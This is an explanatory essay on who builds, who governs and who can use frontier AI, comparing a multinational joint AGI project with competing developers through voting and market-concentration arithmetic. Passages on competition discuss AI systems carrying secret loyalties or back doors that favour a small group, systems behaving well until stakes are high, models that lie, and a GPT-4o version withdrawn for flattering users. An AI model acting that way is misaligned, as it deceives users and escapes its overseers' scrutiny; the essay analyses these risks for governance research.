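# Who can build, who decides and who can use frontier AI: three dimensions of power in a joint project and in a race

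## Three separate questions: who can build frontier AI, who decides its use, and who can use it

Frontier AI means the most advanced general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build these systems, at a cost that few other organisations could meet, and researchers are writing more about whether governments should leave the work to them. One proposal is a joint project, meaning a single project to build frontier AI that several governments fund and oversee, usually with a ban on rival projects among its members. Writers usually contrast this with a race, in which several companies or states each try to build the most advanced AI first. Each approach has critics who say it would concentrate power, whether in the joint project or in the racing companies.

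Both may be right, because "this plan concentrates power" can refer to builders, deciders or users. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is about builders. It proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies with priority access to the most advanced chips, and acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme in which one country, one company or even one person holds almost all global power. That worry is about who decides, and adding builders would not remove it if they all answered to the same government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) discusses "concentrated access", where only a few organisations can use powerful systems, and adds that wide diffusion has its own difficulties, so neither is automatically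 safe.

Definitions in the field often fail to separate these meanings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, ties the centralisation of power to groups with "access to or ownership of" powerful AI. But a hospital that rents a model has access, and it would be odd to call it powerful in the same way as the company that owns the model and can end that access. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, treats the subject more carefully. Its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if all Western development moved into one project, and identifies separate ways this would further concentrate power: rival projects would disappear, the rest of the world would get less access to advanced AI, and the project would grow closer to the US government.

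Those routes correspond roughly to three dimensions of power. *Capability* is the ability to build frontier AI. *Decision authority* is the power to decide what a system is trained to do, when it is released, who may use it, and for what. *Access* is the ability to use a system, from sending it questions to running one's own copy.

### Capability: who can build

Building a frontier system takes chips, money, skilled staff and methods. Developers use "compute" to mean both the chips and the calculations they perform. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through the chips and adjusts, step by step, the many numbers that make up the model, called its weights. Whoever holds the weights and enough chips can run the model, but these alone are not enough to build the next one. Here, "capability" means the ability to build a frontier system, and what a finished model can do is called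 its "performance".

Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people, though some definitions are stricter than others. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also requires that the AI do the work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, and acknowledges that others use the term for something much less demanding.

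The simplest measure of how widely capability is spread is the number of independent builders, counting laboratories under one owner as one. This count ignores differences in size, so economists often use the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, expressed as fractions. A monopoly scores 1. Five firms with equal shares score 5 × 0.2², or 0.2. If one of the five has 60% and the others have 10% each, the index doubles to 0.4, although the count is still five.

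Competition authorities use the same index with percentages, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which explains when mergers look unlawful, classes any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Even a race among five equal companies would count as highly concentrated by this standard, since it scores 2,000, though a race among six would score 1,667 and fall below the threshold. With shares as fractions, a merger of two firms raises the index by twice the product of their shares, so if two of the five merged, it would rise from 0.2 to 0.28. Going from four equal projects to one would raise it from 0.25 to 1.

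Applying the index to AI requires choosing what to measure shares of. Shares of the compute used for frontier training reflect capability better than shares of sales, the obvious choice for an antitrust lawyer, because a company can sell a lot of AI without building any. However, outsiders can only estimate compute shares. When shares are hard to measure, or a gap separates the significant competitors from smaller rivals, the Department of Justice says officials may count the significant competitors instead. Frontier AI plausibly meets both conditions, which is a reason to report the count alongside the index.

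Either number could also go out of date quickly. Some authors expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that a small lead may become a very large one. If five builders were nearly equal when it began, one might be far ahead of the other four by the end.

### Decision authority: who decides

A project can have nine members but a single decision-maker. One way to see where authority lies is to find the smallest number of members who can act, and the smallest number who can stop the others from acting.

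The *sufficient group* is the smallest set of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to put a system to a given use. The *blocking group* is the smallest set who can stop that use by refusing. Both ideas come from the mathematics of voting, in which a "simple game" is a list of the groups that can win a vote. *The topology of simple games* (2025) calls a winning coalition minimal if every smaller group inside it would lose, and calls a losing coalition blocking if everyone outside it would lose too. The sufficient group is the smallest of the minimal winning coalitions, which can differ in size. The formal definition of blocking covers only losing coalitions, but the blocking group here can also include a person who can act alone, since that person can decline.

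One of the paper's examples has four players. Players 1 and 2 can win together, and so can players 2, 3 and 4, so the smallest sufficient group has two members. But the other three cannot win without player 2, so the smallest blocking group has only one. A project with this structure would look collective but still give one member a veto.

If a project has *n* members with equal votes and *q* of them must agree, the smallest sufficient group has *q* members and the smallest blocking group has *n* − *q* + 1. The two sizes always add up to *n* + 1, so each additional vote required to act reduces the number needed to block by one. In a project with nine members, a bare majority rule requires five to act and five to block, while unanimity requires nine to act and one to block.

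Unequal votes can make both groups small even when a project has many members. Forethought's 2026 plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" has nine founding governments but gives the United States 52% of the votes, so the United States alone is a sufficient group for any decision made by simple majority. The groups can also differ between decisions in the same project, because founders commonly set a higher voting threshold for a few serious decisions than for everyday business. A claim that authority is widely shared should therefore specify which decisions it covers.

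These counts cover only legal rights. Someone else, such as the company that runs the machines, may have custody, meaning physical and technical control of the weights and data centres. The host government, meaning the government on whose territory a developer or its data centres are located, may also be able to take custody. If votes do not bind whoever has custody, the sufficient group would be smaller in practice than in the treaty.

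### Access: who can use it

Most users of frontier AI run it on somebody else's servers. Software that connects to a model this way has API (application programming interface) access, which the model's owner can limit or end. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of access from closed to open. At the closed end, only a select group of developers may know that a model exists. Then come gated access, hosted access and APIs, and downloads with some components held back.

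A measure of access should record who can use a system, how long they wait after the developer has it, and whether the owner can revoke their access. Access may be open to member governments, vetted companies or any paying customer. The wait is partly for safety. In a staged release, as Seger and colleagues explain, a developer releases successively larger and more powerful versions and uses the intervals to study how people use and misuse them. But the delay also means that only the developer can use its best system, and a six-month gap would matter far more during an intelligence explosion than in an ordinary year.

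A developer's stated policy is an unreliable guide to who can actually use its technology. Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers and others it approved case by case, but someone leaked them publicly a week later. Google researchers withheld the code for a technique that copies the style of images because of the risk of misuse, but one person reproduced it in 11 days and published the result. Seger and colleagues cite both cases as a warning against naive trust in restrictive release policies. Conversely, publishing a model's weights does not give everyone access, because large models need a lot of compute to run and people without it can make little use of a download.

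Knowing that people have access also doesn't tell us the terms on which they have it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, accepts that a few large companies can make advanced AI widely available, but considers the problem worst when the people affected cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change provider or obtain a review. A service with a billion users but no appeals process would score well for admission and badly for withdrawal on the measure above.

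### Two worlds compared

A worked example shows how far the dimensions can come apart. World A has one joint project. Nine states take part with one vote each, and six must agree before the project acts. World B has five companies of equal size, each with one person who makes every decision. (Real companies have boards and investors, and real states have parliaments and courts. The example leaves all of them out.)

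| Measure | World A: joint project of nine states | World B: five equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent builders | 1 | 5 |
| Herfindahl index | 1 | 0.2 |
| Sufficient group, for each system | 6 states | 1 person |
| Blocking group, for each system | 4 states | 1 person |
| Refusals needed to keep a use off every system | 4 states | 5 people |
| Access | open | open |

"Open" in the last row means only that the description so far does not settle the matter.

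Capability in World A is as concentrated as the index allows, but decision authority is less concentrated there than in World B. No state in World A can use the system for anything without the agreement of five others, whereas one person at each company in World B can decide alone. Someone who fears monopoly and someone who fears one-man rule could therefore rank the two worlds in opposite orders without either being mistaken.

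The worlds also differ in what it takes to prevent a use of AI. In World A, four states can stop a use that everyone should refuse, such as help with a biological weapon. In World B, each head can stop it only at his or her own company, so all five must refuse. World B's structure is an advantage when a use does a lot of good, because a fifth company could still offer it after four had refused, whereas four refusals in World A would block it.

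The two worlds also differ in consistency. Any two groups of six among nine states share at least three members, so World A's states cannot approve both a policy and its opposite unless at least three of them vote for both. The five companies in World B can follow five incompatible policies at once, which may be healthy variety or a lack of control, depending on the policies.

A single number can hide the difference between World A and World B. For example, the fewest decision-makers who could together direct all the world's frontier AI is six in World A and five in World B. These numbers are close, but each of the five in World B already directs a fifth of the total alone, while a group of five in World A directs none of it. Averaging the index and the group sizes would do no better, because nobody has a way to convert between builders and votes.

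The figure of six is also somewhat doubtful, because it depends on nine governments deciding independently. If five of them always follow a sixth, the sufficient group is in effect one government, and World A combines the weaknesses of monopoly and personal rule.

Access could be wide or narrow in either world. The project in World A could sell API access to the whole world as soon as it finishes a model, or it could reserve the model for nine governments. The companies in World B could publish their weights, or they could keep their best systems for their own research and sell last year's. Forethought expects competing developers to give wider access because competition rewards firms that sell better products sooner, but this is a prediction about incentives and does not follow from the number of builders alone. Which world is more concentrated therefore depends on whether we mean who can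 build AI, who decides its use, or who can use it, and which world is safer is even harder to answer.

The three dimensions can be defined separately, but they are not independent in practice. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the first project to build AGI in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The project might hand power back to others by publishing its models or giving the weights to political leaders, but that choice would be its own. Its ability to build AGI would therefore give it authority over how AGI is used, and everyone else's access would depend on its decision.

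### What "democratising AI" can mean

AI companies often promise to "democratise" AI, the opposite of concentrating it, but this word is also ambiguous. Seger and colleagues distinguish four things the companies may mean: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits or its governance.

Democratising use means widening access by making AI tools easy for many people to obtain and operate. Microsoft, for example, said that it wanted to make AI "accessible to all". Democratising governance means spreading decision authority, or influence over decisions about how people use, develop and share AI. Seger and colleagues want this influence to extend to everyone AI affects. World A meets that standard only in part, because nine governments share its decisions but the rest of the world has no vote.

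Democratising development fits the three questions less neatly. Seger and colleagues use the term to mean that more people help to design and build AI. One of their examples is BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. More than 1,000 volunteers built it over a year, while the company Hugging Face coordinated the work and the French government funded it. Yet the Herfindahl index still counts a thousand contributors to one model as a single builder, and perhaps none of them could have built it alone. Other methods they list, such as letting outsiders study and modify a finished model, are forms of deep access. Only help that enables another group to train its own frontier system spreads capability in the strict sense.

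Profits fit none of the three dimensions and are best treated separately. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal that Seger and colleagues describe, an AI company would bind itself to donate a meaningful part of its profits once they passed a substantial fraction of world economic output, for example 1%. The company would still make all its own decisions. Profits do affect power indirectly, because whoever keeps them can buy chips and hire staff, and so has a better chance of building the next system.

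The four goals can conflict, and the sharpest conflict is between governance and the rest. Seger and colleagues point out that a public with a real say might choose to restrict AI. Societies already restrict certain medicines, and states limit nuclear weapons by treaty. An AI tool that finds new drugs is a good candidate for restriction because pharmaceutical researchers gain a lot from it, most other people gain little from using it themselves, and someone could use it to discover toxins. A few licensed users could run the tool, and everyone who needs the resulting medicines could still get them. Decision authority would then be widely shared, and the public would have chosen to keep access narrow.

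Wide access can also result from a decision that one company makes by itself. Stability AI openly released its image model, Stable Diffusion, which gave many people access that nobody could withdraw. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, defended the release by arguing that no "centralised, unelected entity" should control such powerful technology. Seger and colleagues observe that he did not address how, or by whom, such an important decision should be made.

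The authors conclude from cases like these that governance comes first, and that wider use or development is good only if the people affected want it. They would rather companies said "broad accessibility" when that is all they mean. The distinction between use, development and governance holds up well, but one objection to putting governance first is that access may have some value that does not depend on a vote. A majority can vote to shut out a minority, or nine governments can vote to shut out everyone else, and those who lose access may reasonably feel that a fair procedure does not make up for the loss.

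*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that "democratization", as currently used, means that businesses use AI widely but communities have no control over it. For large systems, it considers anything more illusory, because building them takes so much organisation, equipment and energy. Users lease access and the owner keeps control. BLOOM, a volunteer project from 2022, suggests that "illusory" is too strong for large models in general, but it is weak evidence about who could build frontier models now.

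Proposals for distributing these three kinds of power fall into three main groups. Supporters of a joint project with shared decisions accept a single builder so that several governments must agree before the project takes the most serious steps. Supporters of competition want to keep several developers, because they expect rivals to be a more durable check than rules that a monopolist could later drop. Supporters of division would separate a project's functions, such as training models and selling access to them, or spread its ownership widely, so that no one body holds all of the power.

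## The case for one joint project with shared decisions

"Intelsat for AGI", by the philosopher William MacAskill, is one of the most detailed plans for a joint project. Forethought published it in January 2026, and it is named after Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. MacAskill wants to concentrate capability in one developer, because a developer without close rivals can be careful without being overtaken. He also wants several governments to share authority over that developer, so that none of them can use it to dominate the others.

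He thinks most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on building AGI, whether in law or in practice, and from a limit on the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship. But his first requirement is political feasibility, which in practice means terms that the US government would accept. This requirement explains many of the odder parts of the design.

### Why have only one builder

The main argument for a monopoly is that it could pause to test its systems without falling behind a rival. A company in a close race loses ground whenever it stops to test, so it has a reason to test less. MacAskill thinks that during an intelligence explosion a developer would gain a great deal from being able to pause for even a few months, partly because AI systems could by then do much of the safety research. A single project could also develop helpful uses of AI early, ban the most dangerous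 ones, and more easily protect its weights from theft.

The plan would speed AI up at first. MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it gets decisively ahead. He accepts that AGI would arrive sooner, and would "gladly trade" that time for more control over development later, including the ability to stop and start. This only works if the project does get ahead. If China stayed outside and kept pace, the project would have brought AGI sooner without gaining any ability to pause.

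The same argument would support a purely American project, which would have one builder and fewer people to consult, so the case for including other governments has to depend on the second aim.

### Why put several governments in charge

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a version of a Forethought note posted for comment, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar (2026) explain why it matters so much who governs the project. Whoever builds AGI has to decide how it should behave, and would probably write this down in a constitution or "model specification". MacAskill and Hadshar expect the project's governing board to make the final decisions about this document, including when it is unclear or needs changing. The board would then control the AGI and the systems the project built afterwards.

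If a large enough intelligence explosion followed, the project might soon have superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. MacAskill and Hadshar think the project could then automate almost the whole economy, disarm other military powers and stop anyone else from building a rival. The board's voting rules would in effect be the constitution of a world government, even if nobody had intended this. MacAskill and Hadshar don't claim to know how likely this is. It depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how much of it stays inside one project, and they think the evidence cannot rule out an extreme case.

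A company is the least likely kind of developer to end up in this position, because its own government can monitor it and take it over. But MacAskill and Hadshar don't find this reassuring, because they expect that the government would step in and hastily set up a national project without allies. If no government stepped in, a chief executive, or at best the company's largest shareholders, might control the AGI.

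The authors therefore prefer a project that several governments control from the beginning, but they acknowledge that outsiders would find it harder to restrain. Other countries could restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment, but a coalition would have more military power, might contain the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer potential enemies. So a joint project may be more likely than a national one to end up governing the world, even if it is less likely to leave one person in charge.

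MacAskill gives two reasons to expect a coalition to resist autocracy. Each member would fear that the others might use the project to disempower it, so it would demand checks and balances before joining. He also thinks that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats. Any one leader might be an exception, but the median leader in a group ranked from least to most authoritarian is much less likely to be one.

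He and Hadshar illustrate this with a deliberately simple model. Suppose the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses at any given time. If one leader controls the project, the risk that someone tries to make it autocratic is 20%. If *n* countries would have to act together, the risk is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16% for four countries.

Multiplying these risks together assumes that the leaders would turn authoritarian independently of one another. Ebenezer Dukakis, who commented on the note, doubts that they would. People often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home, and once national elections affected global governance, the same political camps might compete in every member country. If one political wave had a 5% chance of capturing all the governments, adding members could never bring the risk below 5%. That would still be much lower than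 20%, so the objection weakens the case for a coalition but doesn't defeat it.

Restricting control to democracies is harder to justify. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that a global democracy is probably infeasible, because the United States would have to give up too much power, and that the gain from it would be smaller than it looks. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with only 31% in the countries most likely to join.

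The point about feasibility is stronger than the other two. Counting in orders of magnitude makes excluding about seven billion people look like a small loss. That may be acceptable if the aim is a diversity of moral views, but not if each of those people has a claim to be heard. The survey recorded what citizens told an interviewer, which may be a poor guide to how their governments would run an AGI project.

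Any arrangement is also meant to be temporary, since designing a world government is very hard and people may do it better with AGI's help. MacAskill's draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI being developed, or in 2045 if that is sooner. But if the intelligence explosion is as fast as assumed in the world-government argument, most of the important decisions could come within those five years and would be settled by the interim votes. Whoever controlled the project by then would have little reason to renegotiate.

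### How the plan distributes capability and access

The nine founding members would be the five countries that already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes" (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are essential to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan is also essential, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. Both Taiwan and China could join later as non-founding members. MacAskill admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

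Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations outside the project unless the project approved. They would also have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its AI. Several laboratories might therefore continue as contractors, but they would count as one builder because they would all work for the same owner. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States.

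Access would depend on a country's standing. Members could buy frontier chips and would share the profits in proportion to their investment. Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they had verifiably not tried to train a model above the threshold without permission, and had not attacked members, for example by hacking. They could then buy API access to models that the project chose to open, trade in AI products and receive a fraction of the profits. They would also get a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would get none of these benefits, and members would exclude them from all AI-related trade.

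The plan would therefore give many countries access in exchange for giving up capability. The access would be shallow, because these countries could rent only what the project chose to offer. It would also be revocable, and most of them would have little or no say in the vote on whether they were still in good standing. A purely national project would not need to offer even this much. MacAskill wants outsiders to benefit partly out of fairness and partly because a country with something to lose has less reason to steal the weights or start its own race.

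### What the votes would allow

Votes would be allocated by equity, or share of ownership. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing, half split equally among them and half in proportion to population. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to governments, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote. The calculations that follow, which are not MacAskill's, apply these shares to his voting rules.

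The plan requires a simple majority for most decisions, and the United States can pass or block these alone because the other shareholders together have at most 48% of the votes. This also undermines the argument about the median leader, since a member with more than half of the votes is always the median voter, whatever the other eight leaders are like.

This rule would cover many decisions. The draft treaty lists the "major" decisions that need more than a simple majority, including which company builds AGI, what limits apply to its constitution, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. The list does not include approving a training run outside the project or changing the 10²⁷ threshold. On a plain reading, the United States could therefore exempt an American company from the ban on outside training with its own vote alone, as long as the company accepted the oversight. Its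 majority would give it influence over who can build AI as well as how people use it.

Major decisions require two-thirds of the votes. The United States can block any of them, because everyone else together holds only 48%. To pass one, it needs another 14.7 percentage points if every share counts towards the total. The other eight founders hold 15%, which brings the nine to 67%, just over the threshold. If the eight split their 15% equally, each would have 1.875%, and losing one would leave the founders with about 65%, so they would need votes from non-founders.

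The result changes if only the shares of countries that can vote count towards the total, and the 23% is either unsold or owned entirely by companies. It is also unclear whether the reserved 10% would carry votes. Votes follow equity, which suggests it would, but only countries with more than 1% of the investment get seats on the board of governors, which suggests it might not.

| Shares that count in a major decision | US share of the votes | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
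|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52% | No |
| Founders' shares and the reserved 10% | 52/77, or 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders' shares only | 52/67, or 77.6% | Yes |

In the second row, the United States would fall below two-thirds if other governments bought more than one of the 23 percentage points. In the third row, they would have to buy more than 11. Whether the United States could pass major decisions alone might therefore depend on how many shares other governments happened to buy, which is an odd basis for a check on world dictatorship.

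Under a second condition in MacAskill's summary, two-thirds of the founding members must also agree to any major decision. Each founder counts once, so six of the nine must agree, and the United States would need at least five of the others. Four founders could stop a major decision even if they had less than a tenth of the votes between them. But the draft treaty at the end of the same document leaves this condition out and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. The omission may be an oversight in what MacAskill calls work in progress, but most of the allies' power depends on this condition.

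If China joined and bought the whole 23%, it would have more votes than the eight smaller founders combined, and together with the United States it would have 75%. The two governments would still need five more founders to meet the founders' condition. Without that condition, they could settle any major question even if all eight of the others voted against them. Amending the treaty is also a major decision under the draft, so if the United States reached two-thirds alone and the condition was missing, it could rewrite the treaty by itself.

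MacAskill and Hadshar's model gives a rough estimate of how much the condition reduces the risk of an attempt at autocracy. If each leader again has an independent 20% chance of being authoritarian, the risk is 20% when the United States can act alone. If the United States needs the support of at least five of the other eight founders, at least five of their leaders must also be authoritarian, which has about a 1% chance. The risk then falls to about 0.2%, a hundredth of the original. The precise figures mean little, because both independence and the 20% are assumptions, but almost all of the reduction comes from one clause. The reduction applies only to attempts that need a major decision.

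The allies could thus block decisions but not impose them. They could stop a deployment they thought was dangerous, but even all eight together could not order a safety test that the United States opposed. They could also bargain, for example by withholding approval for a new model until the United States accepted changes to the model's constitution. This would give them real influence as long as the United States wanted something that required their consent.

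The power to refuse also has a gap, because enforcing the project's agreements is on the list of major decisions, and the United States could therefore block any attempt to enforce them against itself. MacAskill also proposes kill switches on the data centres and encryption keys split among the founders to guard against an American breach, but the value of these safeguards depends on who holds the switches and keys rather than on voting rights.

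This imbalance is deliberate. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over only a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. This is meant to make the project more acceptable to Washington and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. It may well be a good bargain if those few decisions are the ones that could lead to dictatorship, but it gives the other countries a say in far fewer decisions than a phrase like "nine governments share control" suggests.

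### Doubts and replies

MacAskill calls his support for a joint project tentative. He believes it is better than the other options he considers feasible, including an American government project, regulated private companies and a project led by the United Nations. He hesitates mainly because this form of government would be very unusual, its decisions might be slow or incompetent, and it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. In a footnote he adds that he has become more hesitant since first writing the plan. He now gives more weight to the possibility that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

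These changes affect the argument's basic premises. If the explosion is mild, the first project is less likely to become a world government, and a short pause is less valuable. If companies have good commercial reasons to make their systems safe, a monopoly is less necessary. The case for one project is strongest for people who expect rapid change and don't trust the market to handle it.

Some readers objected to the distribution of votes. One argued that the Five Eyes would hold 67% and could impose any major decision, making the plan a permanent world dictatorship by five countries. The arithmetic is wrong, because 67% is the combined share of all nine founders. If the smaller founders had equal shares, the Five Eyes would have 59.5%. The summary also requires six founders to agree, and the Five Eyes are only five. But the complaint has some force against the treaty text, because if only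 the founders' shares counted, the United States would not need the other four Five Eyes countries.

Another commenter, damc4, challenged the preference for governments over companies. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that democratic government is the best approach to political power that anyone has tried. The commenter replied that nobody has tried it when elected officials could seize so much power so quickly, and that a few people inside a government might use AGI for their own benefit, just as executives could. This is a good reason not to rely on the word "democratic" alone. The objection is weaker against a project in which several governments can refuse a decision, because a faction that captured one government would not control the rest.

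One reply defended the plan against MacAskill's own worry about concentration by pointing out that several companies might not stay evenly matched through an intelligence explosion. Even if they did, their chief executives might all be American and share similar political and ethical views, which would make them more of a clique than the leaders of nine countries. The decision-makers' independence matters as much here as in the model of the 20% risk, and counting companies can overstate it just as counting governments can.

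### Whether the United States would agree

MacAskill thinks allies could offer the United States money, talented staff and priority access to chips. They could also threaten to withhold chips and the machines that make them, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project. He suggests that the smaller founders form a coalition before they approach Washington, because they would bargain better together.

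Haydn Belfield, who proposes a similar allied partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is doubtful about the last threat. A project without the United States could combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making with British and Canadian talent, and might be competitive. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for defence against China, so he considers such a project very much a second-best option for the allies. It would be useful mainly as a way to make the United States prefer to include them.

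MacAskill expects much more willingness on both sides if political leaders believe that an intelligence explosion is near. Other countries would then fear total disempowerment and might make threats that seem implausible today. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, in which case cost-sharing would be a larger part of the appeal. He argues that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States. The founders' condition is its largest requirement, so American negotiators would have good reason to try to remove it.

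### Other proposals for a joint project

Belfield compares a private project, a national project and a US-led allied project on seven properties. He ranks the allied project first on five: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate. Shared decision-making creates a difficulty for any plan of this kind. Belfield expects an allied project to be safer and less prone to misuse partly because it would include several decision-makers, but he lists joint decision-making among the disadvantages for the US government.

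Belfield's preferred model is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which the United States and its allies shared the cost of developing the F-35. The programme sorted its partners into three tiers, which reflected how much they paid, how much technology they received and how early they got the aircraft. A similar arrangement for AI would tie access to money more openly than MacAskill's plan does. Belfield also rules out building AI with China as neither feasible nor desirable, whereas MacAskill would welcome China as an investor with a minority of the votes.

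The idea of a joint project predates both plans. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists earlier proposals for a "Multinational AGI Consortium" and a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory". Under other proposals, countries would share authority over a ban instead of a joint developer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, with their governments as the first members of its Executive Council. In October 2026, about 400 scientists asked for an international body that would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Such a body would oversee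 existing developers without replacing them.

A joint project could also come after a ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global development project as one possible way out of a treaty that restricts AI. The original limits would still apply to everyone outside the project, and the signatories could keep restricting the project itself. According to the paper, this would likely allow a more democratic process and a better balance between development and safety research. It also cautions that the project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination between states and, if it succeeded, could become powerful compared with any single signatory.

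## The case for several competing developers

Any plan for a single developer relies on rules to restrain what could become the most powerful organisation in the world. Supporters of competition doubt that these rules would last. They argue that once only one project can build frontier AI, fewer people will decide how it is used and fewer will have access to it, whatever the founders intended.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, gives the fullest version of this argument. Forethought published it in December 2024 and updated it in March 2025. Hadshar and Davidson define centralisation as merging all the existing AGI projects, or closing all but the leading one, so that only one project does pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data before its developer adapts it for particular uses. Requiring a regulator's approval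 for every large training run would not count as centralisation, because several developers could still build. "Western" mostly means American here, since they assume that AGI will arrive too soon for any developer outside the United States and China to matter.

### How a single builder could narrow authority and access

A competitor has the expertise to notice when another developer does something wrong and a reason to expose it. Hadshar and Davidson are particularly worried about secret loyalties, which are hidden biases in an AI system towards the interests of its developer or a small group. The system might give advice that subtly favours the group, or contain a back door. Few people outside the industry could detect this. If all the developers merged, most of the people who could detect it would work for the same project, which would also have more resources than any one developer had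 before.

Rivals would not catch everything, though. They usually have only API access to each other's systems, so they can test a model's behaviour but cannot examine its weights, and a well-hidden secret loyalty might rarely affect behaviour. Hadshar and Davidson also acknowledge that fierce competition could make secret loyalties easier to install, because a chief executive could more easily justify skipping checks.

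A merger would also remove the commercial pressure to sell good models widely, so Hadshar and Davidson expect the rest of the world to get less access. They have in mind systems far more useful than today's chatbots, so people without access would lose a lot of power relative to those who had it.

A commenter on Forethought's paper doubted this, because a monopolist could charge far more than its running costs and would want the income. Competitors might even sell less. Suppose launching a service costs $10 million, and a company with the market to itself would make $100 million. If several companies launched, competition would push prices down to running costs and each would lose its $10 million, so all of them might stay out. But if nobody is selling, any one of them can make a large profit by launching, and the commenter agreed that markets rarely stay empty.

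The reply was that a monopolist could charge a high price for a weaker model and keep its best one to extend its lead. The commenter accepted that extending its lead might matter more to the monopolist than income. So a single project would probably sell something, but no competitor would force it to sell its best system.

A single project would also grow closer to its host government. Hadshar and Davidson expect developers to work closely with the US government however many there are, but officials have limited time and there is only one president, so a single project would get more attention than each of several would. It would gain access to non-AI resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. In the extreme case, one small group could approve a use of AI that would previously have needed the agreement of both a company and the government.

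Having several developers does not rule this out. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Hadshar sketched a scenario in which AI companies, chip suppliers and host governments gain power together.

### Why competition might be a stronger check than rules

The founders of a single project could try to make up for these losses in its charter. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The charter could also require the project to be open about its AI's abilities and risks, and ban it from political lobbying or investing in media companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes specialised internal audits, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and a response plan for an internal power grab.

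Hadshar and Davidson's central claim is that all such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. Suppose a project's charter requires it to license its newest model to outside companies. If its leaders ignored the requirement, those companies could not get a comparable model elsewhere. A company with close rivals has a reason to sell its newest model even if nobody inspects it or takes it to court, because withholding the model would lose it customers and some of the money for its next training run. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen any plan for a single project that came close to being robust enough, and they ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had huge amounts of power.

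The claim is strongest for access. Customers notice quickly when a company stops selling good products, but they cannot see whether a model has a secret loyalty, and they may tolerate faults that they can see. One participant in the debate on the paper observed that they and many others had switched to more capable models that sometimes lied to them. But OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much, which suggests that customers' complaints have some effect on obvious, everyday problems. Complaints would have much less effect on an AI system that behaved well until the stakes were high.

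Competition may also depend on policy. Hadshar and Davidson consider three reasons why development might concentrate in one project: rising costs, government involvement and a leader that gets too far ahead. They argue that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can enter and cover its costs with half of the revenue. They also point out that antitrust law discourages monopolies, and that a government can involve itself through contracts and partnerships without merging projects. To keep a leader from getting too far ahead, they suggest outside oversight, cheap access for others to models nearly as good as the best, and a requirement that the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best.

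Those last measures are also rules, which a government could drop just as a single project could drop its charter. They would matter most during an intelligence explosion, when a leading company that used AIs as researchers might no longer need customers to stay ahead. Competition would then no longer threaten the survival of the company that most needed a check. Competition would still have some value, though more as a way to protect rules than as a substitute for them. Several rich companies would each have a reason to defend the rules that kept them in business, while a monopoly would face no such opponents.

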